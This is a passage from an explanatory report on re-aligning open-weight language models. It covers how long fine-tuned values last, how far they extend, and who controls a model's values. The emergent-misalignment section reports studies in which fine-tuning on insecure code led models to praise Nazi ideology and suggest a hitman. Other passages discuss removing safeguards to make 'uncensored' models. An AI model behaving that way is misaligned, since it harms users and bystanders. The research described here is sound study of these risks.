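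If one version passes about half the questions, a test needs a separate set of roughly 400 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference. It needs fewer if every version gets the same questions. Each version would also need to be trained several times, because the same procedure can produce different models.

### Which starting point suits which aim

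Until someone runs such an experiment, the choice depends mostly on what a group wants to change and what it can afford to lose.

| Aim | Where to start | Main reason or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change answers on a known set of topics | Instruction-tuned model | It keeps most of the developer's skills, and preference pairs that disagree about values can change its stance |
| Teach a broad value through documents and keep a capable assistant | Base model, with the change grafted onto the assistant | It does less damage than training the assistant on documents, but the new behavior may be weaker |
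| Avoid a slant that came from the developer's post-training | Base model, with instruction data the group has checked | The assistant will probably be less capable and will take on the values of the borrowed data |
| Give the assistant an entirely new character | Base model if the group can afford full assistant training, otherwise the instruction-tuned model | Building a good assistant takes much more data than changing its manner |
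| Remove a habit that came from pretraining, such as agreeing with users' mistakes | Either | The base model has the habit too, so the group needs training aimed at it |
| Find out which stage of training produced a stance | Base model and later checkpoints of a fully open model | The group can repeat one stage at a time with different data |
| Re-align a model released only as an assistant, such as gpt-oss | Instruction-tuned model | The developer has not released a base model |

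## How long new values last and how far they extend

Whichever model a group starts from, the model's new values may be weaker than the group's tests suggested. Further training can erase them, and they may hold only in the language and kinds of situation that the re-alignment training covered. The re-alignment training may also have changed the model's conduct or damaged its skills in ways the group didn't intend.

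The new values can be erased only if someone trains the model again, because its weights don't change while people use it. A group that re-aligns a model once and then runs it without further training should worry more about how far the values extend and about side effects. But many groups later update their model or adapt it to a new product, and their customers may do the same.

### Why fine-tuned values may fade

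The best-known account of why values fade is *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It attributes the fading to elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining when trained further.

Their explanation treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Storing a token takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes four. Training makes the tokens in the training text more probable, so the text takes fewer bits to store.

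A model of limited size can't compress all its training data equally well. It saves the most space overall by fitting the largest dataset most closely, since a small saving per token adds up over more tokens there. Ji and colleagues worked out what happens when a little new data joins a huge pretraining set and a much smaller alignment set. They summarize the result as

$$F \propto |D_i|\cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{D_i}\big)$$

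Here |*D<sub>i</sub>*| is the size of a dataset, and Δ*D*<sub>KL</sub> is how much further the model's output moves from that dataset. *F* is the same for every dataset, like the force on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the new data moves the model about 1,000 times as far from the alignment set as from the pretraining set. The ratio is even larger between a real pretraining set and the data for a short fine-tune, so the fine-tune should be very easy to undo.

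The derivation assumes that the model trains on all three datasets pooled together. In practice, a model trains on them one after another, and recent data tends to have more influence than its size would suggest. Ji and colleagues also assume that the datasets are independent and have a particular statistical shape, and they name the assumption about shape as their main theoretical limitation. If the pretraining text already contains a lot of writing about a moral stance, data teaching that stance would not be independent of it, and the stance might fade more slowly.

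Ji and colleagues' experiments don't depend on the derivation. In one, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at three points. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). They conclude that undoing alignment is easier than adding it. But the loss might also have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

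The other experiment is closer to what a group would worry about. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. The models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower after the negative training. The drop was steep at the start and then leveled off. It was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

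These tests covered safety and cheerfulness in small models, and the later data directly opposed the earlier data. They do not show whether a contested moral stance fades under unrelated training, or how quickly.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite Ji's work as a reason to teach values through documents. They argue that later training quickly erases fine-tuned behavior, while behavior from pretraining is far more robust. But if durability comes from the amount of data, writing the documents like pretraining text won't by itself make the values last longer. Their animal experiment used only 5 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with a pretraining corpus.

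Even a much larger set of documents gave little protection against later training in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which a model chose between a fair charter and the cheapest crew. They had trained the model on 190 million tokens about the charter, but just 164 conflicting examples in a later set of 8,192 reversed its behavior. Those 164 examples contained 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures). In a model trained on documents about profit, the same number of opposing examples cut the cheapest choice from 92% to 46%. In this setting, the content of the latest examples affected behavior far more than the volume of earlier text.

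### Helpfulness data and coding data

Most later training has nothing to do with a group's values, but it can still weaken them. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless and widely used instruction datasets, weakened models' safety training. They also broke it with just ten examples written for that purpose. In a later comparison, training on code did less damage to safety than training on general chat.

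Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, asked whether the same is true of a moral value. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests and answers from Dolly and another, with the same settings, on 5,000 programming tasks from the Magicoder dataset. They also trained two copies with GRPO, using 1,500 prompts each. The table shows scores on the 30 English questions in a later version of ANIMA, the animal welfare benchmark.

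| Further training | ANIMA score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Helpfulness data, SFT | 35.7% |
| Coding data, SFT | 65.2% |
| Helpfulness data, GRPO | 15.4% |
| Coding data, GRPO | 30.3% |

One question came from a rancher whose land was overrun by several hundred wild horses. The model trained on Dolly recommended culling and fencing and gave a price per head. The model trained on code also listed culling first, but it said that killing the horses humanely would be difficult and suggested fertility control and relocation.

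The loss after SFT on helpfulness data is clearly statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 33 points. The small gain after SFT on coding data is not significant, and the true effect could range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15. Seawell and colleagues suggest that answering everyday requests uses the same parts of the model as moral judgment, while programming uses others, but they did not examine the model's internals to check.

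Reinforcement learning with GRPO on coding data cut the score by half, a worse result than the paper's conclusion that coding data preserves values would suggest. Helpfulness data lowered the score further, but the two runs used different reward models as well as different prompts. The lower score after helpfulness training could come from its reward model, which may have penalized answers that brought up animals unprompted. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge this and say the comparison applies only to the two training setups as a whole.

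Their SFT comparison also lacked a third kind of data, such as mathematics, so the result could mean that coding data is unusually harmless or that Dolly is unusually harmful. Dolly contains typos and factual errors. The researchers checked 20 answers from the model trained on it, and two were garbled. That model's score also fell from 56% to 22% on control questions, which check whether a model can tell what deserves moral concern. Some of the lost compassion may therefore be a general loss of quality.

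The researchers also had no comparison model that received the same later training without the animal documents. Coding data may have improved the model's answers in general, which would raise its ANIMA score even if some of the compassion it learned from the documents had faded.

Two runs of a broader benchmark, Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty (MORU), gave contradictory results. In the first, on 67 English scenarios, the model trained on code scored 71.9% and the one trained on Dolly scored 46.4%, compared with 58.0% before either training. The second run added Hindi and Malay versions of the same scenarios, and the gap in English was only 2.8 points and not significant. The researchers attribute the small overall gap in that run mainly to weak answers in Hindi, but this can't explain why the English gap shrank too. The 25-point difference is not reliable evidence until someone replicates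 it.

### New languages, roles and pressure

The animal documents and all the later SFT data were in English, but ANIMA also has 84 questions in other languages. On these, the model scored 38.6% before further training, 22.9% after Dolly and 48.6% after coding data. Training on Dolly in English therefore lowered scores in other languages too, by about 16 points compared with 24 in English. The pattern held in every language with at least three questions. In Hebrew, for example, the model scored 7.8% after Dolly and 55.6% after coding data, though no language had more than ten questions.

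Seawell and colleagues take this as evidence that the documents' values lie deep in the model. The results are consistent with that, but a model that never saw the animal documents might also have scored better in Hebrew after training on coding data than after training on Dolly. A group that serves people in several languages should assume that the values it trains into a model may be weaker outside the training language, and that later training in one language can weaken them in every language.

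A model's stance can also change with the role a prompt assigns. Zhang and colleagues asked ten models about value conflicts, such as whether a government should monitor all data to prevent terrorism. For that question, they requested a neutral answer, then a security official's view, then a civil rights activist's. Across ten values and the ten models, the neutral answer fell between the two assigned views in 93 of 100 cases. When the researchers demanded a binding choice under high stakes and a time limit, the models gave less weight to pleasure and more to security and reaching the goal.

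Nobody had re-aligned these models for the study, but models that outsiders re-align will face the same prompts. A model that a nonprofit has trained to protect privacy may argue for surveillance when a customer tells it to act as a security adviser. That could be fine in a debating tool but a serious failure in a model that approves requests for data. The group should decide which roles may override its principles, then train and test the model on roles that may and roles that may not.

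A model's statements about its values can also stay the same while its choices change. After Baines and colleagues reversed their model's behavior with the 164 conflicting examples, it retained its knowledge of the charter, endorsed it in conversation and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. But it chose the charter's crew less and less often as the extra cost rose, while the model trained without those examples kept choosing that crew.

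Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect on behavior. Baines and colleagues grafted the charter documents onto Google's Gemma 4 assistant, then trained it on examples in which the fair choice of crew was also the cheapest. When the fair and cheapest choices differed, the model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model after SFT, but only 8 points more often after GRPO without written reasoning. After GRPO, both models usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheapest crew.

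This and OpenAI's finding that document training made no difference to models working as agents suggest that the evidence is weakest on whether new values extend to a model's actions. A group whose model will do more than answer questions needs to test how the model acts when following the principle means giving something up.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change more of a model's behavior than a group wants. In 2025, researchers led by Jan Betley reported that teaching a model one narrow bad habit could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues extended this work in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

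After fine-tuning on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The more recent GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same fine-tuning.

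Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent its examples imply. Someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is untrustworthy, and training may make the model more like such a person in general. Base models showed the effect too, so a group can't avoid it by starting from one.

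This matters for re-alignment because example answers about morals always imply something about the speaker. Suppose a group trains a model to tell the daughter of the driver with dementia to inform his doctor, and every answer is curt about her promise. The model might learn to care about other road users or to dismiss users' loyalties. Answers that explain why the promise matters and why safety outweighs it should make the second lesson less likely, for the same reason that training on insecure code was harmless when users openly requested it.

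#### How common it is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open-weight models. Only two models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible overall.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, including several kinds of bad advice, and measured eight behaviors, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behavior *b*, they calculated

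$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

where *r* is the rate of bad answers. A rise from 60% to 80% uses up half the remaining room, so it counts as 0.5. The average over all behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama 3.3 70B at 0.306.

The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to finish neutral sentences, while Domingues and colleagues used questions aimed at specific behaviors. After training on insecure code, models showed no misalignment on average on the eight questions used in most earlier research, but the measure of discrimination rose by 0.18. A group that tests models with only a few general questions could miss such a change.

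Qwen3.8-27B's score looks encouraging for outsiders because Nous Research made Arete from that model, but the model's values might shift more under a method that updates all its weights. Domingues and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers because of the model's unusual design. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

These studies used deliberately harmful datasets. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no misalignment, so a group that trains on careful examples faces a much smaller risk.

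#### Whether stopping early helps

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one without misalignment. In five of seven cases, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful about stopping training early, because their Qwen model's coding kept improving after misalignment appeared.

Stopping training early worked much less well when the training subject was close to morality. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Re-alignment data is about moral judgment by design, so it probably resembles the medical case more than the coding one.

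It may be possible to predict misalignment before fine-tuning a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. They also varied the learning schedule, but found none that clearly gave better-aligned models for the same success on the narrow task.

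### Lost skills and missing facts

Domingues and colleagues also measured how much the models' scores dropped on tests of science knowledge, grade-school math and instruction following. Ministral lost 6.7 points on average and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 5.9. The other six models stayed within 1.7 points of where they began.

The share of coherent answers, which those averages don't reflect, fell in all eight models. It fell by 23 points in Ministral and 26.5 in Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen's score on the skills tests rose by one point. Evidently a model can still pick the right answers in an exam while more of its free-form answers ramble or miss the question. Moral advice consists of free-form answers, so a group should have people read some from before and after training rather than rely on exam scores.

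How much a model loses also depends on the method and the starting point. In Nutter and colleagues' experiment, for example, training on animal documents last removed most of a model's ability to do simple math.

Honesty training does not teach a model facts it never learned. It made Qwen 3 more truthful only because the facts were already in the model's weights. Without them, the same training would have made Qwen 3 more willing to answer without teaching it the correct answers.

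A group can add a missing fact to its training data, but the model learns only what the data contains. Suppose a small religious community trains a model on 500 answers that apply its rulings, but the rulings themselves were never in the model's training data. The model can learn the tone of the answers and the habit of citing authority. When someone asks about organ donation, which none of the answers cover, it may invent a ruling in the same confident tone. More examples of confident answers could make this worse.

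A group can find such gaps by asking the same factual question several times in different wordings. If the names and dates in the answers keep changing, the model is probably guessing. The group can then train the model on the source texts or include the relevant passages in the prompt. Including the passages is safer when exact wording matters.

### What easy change means for the three views

A few thousand examples can change a model's stance, which supports the view that a short fine-tune is enough to install a new one. It is also evidence against expecting the new stance to last. If elasticity is right, a stance trained with the developer's larger post-training set should also be harder to change than one trained with an outsider's small set.

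So far, training on documents has shown little advantage in making values last. The best evidence that it does is still *Alignment Pretraining*. But training on Dolly sharply lowered the animal welfare score of a model trained on documents, and a few conflicting examples overrode the charter. Values taught through documents may well survive unrelated training better than values taught through short answers, but nobody has shown that they survive training that contradicts them.

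Elasticity predicts that as new values erode, a model returns toward the attitudes it learned in pretraining. Erosion therefore matters to the view that outsiders need the data, mainly because a group that can't see the pretraining text can't know which attitudes would return. The group can get a rough idea by testing the base model, if the developer has released it.

### Keeping values in place

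The most promising remedy is to mix examples of the group's values into every later round of training. Baines and colleagues varied the amount of document training and the share of later examples that favored one motive, and the later examples had the larger effect. A small share of examples may be enough to protect a value if a small share can overturn one. In the driving example, a company adapting the model to customer service would add some family dilemmas to its service transcripts.

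Mixing has limits. When Baines and colleagues later trained on data in which 10% of examples favored the charter, 10% favored profit and the rest were neutral, both motives weakened. A group therefore also needs to remove examples that contradict its values. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity argument from datasets to single examples, which could help a group find the most damaging ones.

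Seawell and colleagues propose but did not test three methods: adding animal welfare to helpfulness data, training on code before helpfulness data, and freezing some of the model's layers. A lower learning rate has more support. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the coding task. The group can also add its values again after each update, by repeating the fine-tune or by applying the saved weight change to the new weights.

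Any repair needs testing in formats other than the one used to train it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite research in which later fine-tuning fixed a misaligned model in chats but not in other settings. Domingues and colleagues cite a study in which models given common fixes passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained a certain cue.

### A test of durability

The experiment that would compare starting points could also test how long the value lasts, if researchers added copies that learn it from short answers or from preference pairs. They would adjust the amount of training until all the copies expressed the value about equally strongly. Otherwise the value might last longer in one copy only because it started out stronger. Each copy would need its own control, trained on neutral material in the same format.

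The further training would come in steps of perhaps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. One branch would use helpfulness data, another code, another mathematics, and another a small share of examples that contradict the value. After *n* examples, the share of the value that remains is

$$R(n)=\frac{v_{\text{trained}}(n)-v_{\text{control}}(n)}{v_{\text{trained}}(0)-v_{\text{control}}(0)}$$

where *v* is the score on the value. Suppose the trained model starts at 70% and its control at 40%, and after 10,000 examples they score 55% and 45%. The trained model has lost 15 points, but its lead has shrunk from 30 points to 10, so only a third of the value remains.

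The researchers should measure *R* separately for direct questions, questions in other languages, conflicts between values, and tasks in which the model acts and must give something up to follow the value. They should also track general skills and coherence. If documents kept a clearly larger share than short answers in every branch, that would strongly support teaching values to the base model first. If the effects of all the methods faded at about the same rate, a group would do better to choose the cheapest method and repeat it after each update.

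## Who controls a model's values

Further training can replace a model's values, so no developer has final control over the values its model expresses after release. Several parties usually work on a model before anyone asks it a moral question, and each can make changes that the others can't fully undo. Even people who accept these facts disagree about who should decide a model's values.

### The chain of control

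| Party | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| State | What developers must filter out or prevent, and which models public bodies may buy | It has little hold over copies abroad |
| Developer | Everything from the pretraining text to the rewards, and whether to release the weights | It can't recall the weights or stop others from retraining them |
| Group that fine-tunes | The values the model expresses by default | It can't remove the original training data, and the next group can retrain the model again |
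| Host | Which version people get, how far it is compressed, and the filters around it | People can download the weights and run them elsewhere |
| User | The prompt | A prompt affects only the conversation it is part of |

A host can change a model's values without training it. Many hosts run compressed copies to save memory, and compression brought back official-style refusals in Perplexity's R1 1776. The host, or the company behind a product, also usually writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user often can't see.

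Because the developer keeps the training data private, it alone can trace an unwanted stance to particular examples and retrain the model without them. An outside group can only train the released model further, and it has to repeat that work if the developer reuses the data for the next version. The developer also chooses who else sees the data, and therefore who can check its account of where the model's values came from.

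### What licenses allow

Alibaba released Qwen 3 under the Apache 2.0 license, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license. Both licenses let anyone modify the model, sell the result and keep the new training data private. Under Apache 2.0, people who pass on modified files have to mark them as changed, but they don't have to describe the change.

Meta's terms are stricter. Under the Llama 3.1 Community License, anyone who distributes a model built from Llama has to put "Llama" at the start of its name, and the largest technology companies need separate permission. Under its use policy for Llama 4, Meta doesn't license the model to people who live in the European Union or companies based there, so a group based there can't lawfully re-align it, although it could easily obtain the weights.

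Meta also bans uses such as fraud and incitement to violence. But none of these licenses restricts the position a modified model may take on a contested moral question.

### State rules

China regulates what models tell the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, a provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and another 500, on subjects such as China's political system and history, that the model should refuse no more than 5% of the time. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

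The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't bind a Texas lab that retrains Qwen for use elsewhere. But a Chinese developer has little reason to train a separate version for export, so foreign users may get a model whose answers had to satisfy Chinese regulators.

President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts.

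Because of that exception, an openly declared stance may be acceptable where a hidden one is not. The order does not define a neutral answer on immigration. Its main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes.

#### EU duties for those who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties on a model's provider, normally its developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an outsider who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Even then, the outsider has to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

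The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that other criteria apply when the original figure is unavailable. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed limits of a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for those with "systemic risk," a category meant for the most capable models.

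A common estimate of the operations *C* needed to train a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Nous Research trained the 27-billion-parameter Arete twice on 52.8 million tokens, using about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or 0.05% of the lower fixed limit.

A larger project can come much closer. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025) describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 56 billion tokens, which took about 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or 71% of the lower fixed limit. But Meta has disclosed that it trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, so the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the computation used in that training, and Hermes 4 used only about 1% of that limit. If a developer keeps such figures secret, outsiders can face a far stricter limit.

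Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model's values have changed. Nous shifted Qwen's answers on democracy and free speech with about a two-thousandth of the lower compute limit. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the original developer's later fine-tuning never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much it changes the model's values.

A company that fine-tunes a model lightly and sells it in a product counts as the provider of an AI system but not of a model (CMS, *General-purpose AI models*). Since August 2, 2026, such companies have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI (The Brussels Times, *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*). Stricter duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education have been postponed to December 2027 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*). The Commission can now evaluate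 models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the transparency rules do not require a company to tell users that someone has changed a model's moral positions.

### The owner of the machine

Hartford, who later built ReAligned-Qwen3.5, argued in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* that the owner of a computer should decide how a model on it behaves: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compared a model to a toaster, a car and a knife. He also said that safeguards can block legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it.

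His best argument is that there is no single correct alignment, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own. If owners could choose a model's values, people could use a model they trust without first settling whose values are right. He calls this composable alignment, in which each group adds its own values to a model that has none built in.

Hartford claims that setting a model's values requires starting from an unaligned assistant, but later evidence suggests otherwise. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on ordinary example answers can give a model positions nobody planned, so an assistant with no stance may not exist. ReAligned-Qwen3.5 was made by changing the stance of a model that already had one.

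The main objection is that a model's owner can use it to harm people who had no say. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that in 2026 the hosting service Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose safeguards people had removed, up from about 600 in 2024. Hartford asked GPT-4 to explain why he was wrong and published its answer, a version of this objection, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He replied that both sides had some validity but his argument was stronger.

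In his original essay, however, Hartford approves of popular public chatbots refusing dangerous requests, and he holds users responsible for what they do with a model's output. His argument therefore works best for private use. When a hospital runs a model on its own servers, the patients who get the advice don't own the machine, and owning it gives the hospital no special authority over what they should value.

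### The user, through the prompt

Whoever writes the prompt chooses the values of Nous Research's neutrally aligned Hermes models. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) argue in *Hermes 3 Technical Report* that safeguards belong in the system around a model, because a model has very little power to act on its own.

For the question about the father with dementia, one family could tell Hermes to put loyalty to relatives first, and another could tell it to give strangers equal weight. Either family could change its instruction the next day, and neither would have to accept the other's values or fine-tune the model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

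But Nous still had to decide how far to take neutrality. For Hermes 4, Teknium and colleagues wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse. A model generally scores higher for answering, and Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned first, compared with 11.3 for GPT-5. A model scores higher for refusing in only three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. These exceptions are moral judgments that Nous made for its users, though most people would agree with them.

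Nous Research describes Hermes as "user-aligned," but the system prompt usually comes from the business that runs the product. A customer who asks a Hermes-based assistant for advice may get the business's values without knowing it. Many people will never write a moral position into a prompt, so they get the default values. With the largest Hermes 3 model, an empty system prompt doesn't necessarily produce a helpful assistant.

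A model that adapts so readily can also change for reasons unrelated to values. When the Hermes 4 team replaced the word "assistant" with "me" in the hidden label before the model's replies, and added a suitable system prompt, the model often spoke as a peer and gave fewer disclaimers. A host could make such a change without realizing it affects the model's character.

The claim that a model has little power to act was easier to defend in 2024. Some models now carry out long tasks with tools, and they can do damage before anyone reads their output. Safeguards outside the model would help, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch them off.

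### The developer

A developer can protect people who never use the model, and can act before copies spread. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show why this matters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside tests found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Developers also cannot see how people use their open-weight models, and when several organizations have modified a model in turn, it is hard to establish who is responsible for any harm.

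Control over the pretraining data is what most distinguishes the developer from outsiders, who can't filter text that a model has already learned from. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. A separate study found one filtering method ineffective for gpt-oss. Even successful filtering mainly limits a model's knowledge, and some of the danger comes from how it responds to users. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a US counterterrorism center, told NPR that he worries about models that cheerfully encourage someone planning an attack, according to WXXI News.

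Critics object to the concentration of power. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, complains that very few companies decide what is acceptable. He warns that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

Protecting others also justifies only part of what developers do. The same training can teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb, to recite Beijing's position on Taiwan, and to decline to discuss immigration, but only the first of these protects bystanders. Developers have a strong claim to decide how a model responds when an answer could get someone killed. They have a much weaker claim on questions such as whether a daughter should keep a promise to her father, where they have no more authority than anyone else.

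### Affected publics

A fourth answer is that the people a model affects should decide its values together. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) traces this to deliberative democracy, the theory that collective decisions are legitimate when people reach them by exchanging reasons, without coercion or bargaining power. Written principles make this exchange easier. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate a constitution, whereas the choices of hired raters are opaque.

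#### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers then removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or impossible to implement through a constitution, which left 275.

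Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one of them nearly twice the size of the other. The organizers ranked each statement *s* by what they call group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The score multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with a statement. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement. Overall support is 80%, but the score is only 0.475. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The effective cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

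Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well as the second in language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively rather than refuse.

The organizers still made many decisions. They wrote 21 opening statements as examples. They excluded people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial run without this screening had produced poor data. Their survey company's tools could not balance the sample by race. They chose the cutoff to give the public constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the constitution, and *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet studied whether models trained this way follow each principle.

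The ranking rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but it tends to leave out whatever the groups disagree on. Such a constitution would probably give little guidance to anyone who wants to re-align a model on abortion or immigration, because the public disagrees about most clear positions on those issues.

#### Preferences from many people

In another method, people choose between answers instead of writing rules. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 English speakers in many countries, including representative samples from Britain and the United States. Each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see who prefers what.

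But people can choose only from the answers in front of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants picked their favorite of four answers. Each answer leaned toward tradition, security, personal freedom, or reason and social change. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers were almost all secular and focused on personal freedom. Those answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

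When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Standard training methods could not learn traditional preferences from PRISM's original answers, but did much better when the answers varied more. In the driving example, if all four answers recommended telling the doctor, a community that would rather keep the promise could not show this by voting, however many people voted.

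Zhang and colleagues used the more varied method to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. In 44% of cases, people also explained their choices. Outside groups can download the kind of preference data that developers usually withhold.

#### Whether the public gets it right

The most fundamental objection to public input is that the public can be wrong. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and argues that a legitimate process does not guarantee good rules. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks consultation settles what is right, but less so for someone who only wants a fair way to make decisions when people will keep disagreeing. The developers and owners who would otherwise decide can also be wrong.

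If organizers of a large consultation use a language model to summarize thousands of comments, the summary may underrepresent minority views and depend on the order of the comments, according to research cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). The public's influence also depends on when it gets a say. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes alignment from collective control, which includes who takes part at each stage and how their input affects the outcome. By that standard, Collective Constitutional AI gave the public some influence over the principles but no control over the pretraining data or the decision to release a model.

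### What entitles a group to speak for a community

Most re-alignment projects never consult the public. Shisa AI, a company in Tokyo, retrains open-weight models to work better in Japanese, and other teams have built models for Tajikistan, Italy and Switzerland. Such a team may know the language and culture far better than a foreign developer does, but that knowledge does not authorize a company to decide how a Japanese model should answer a question about the death penalty.

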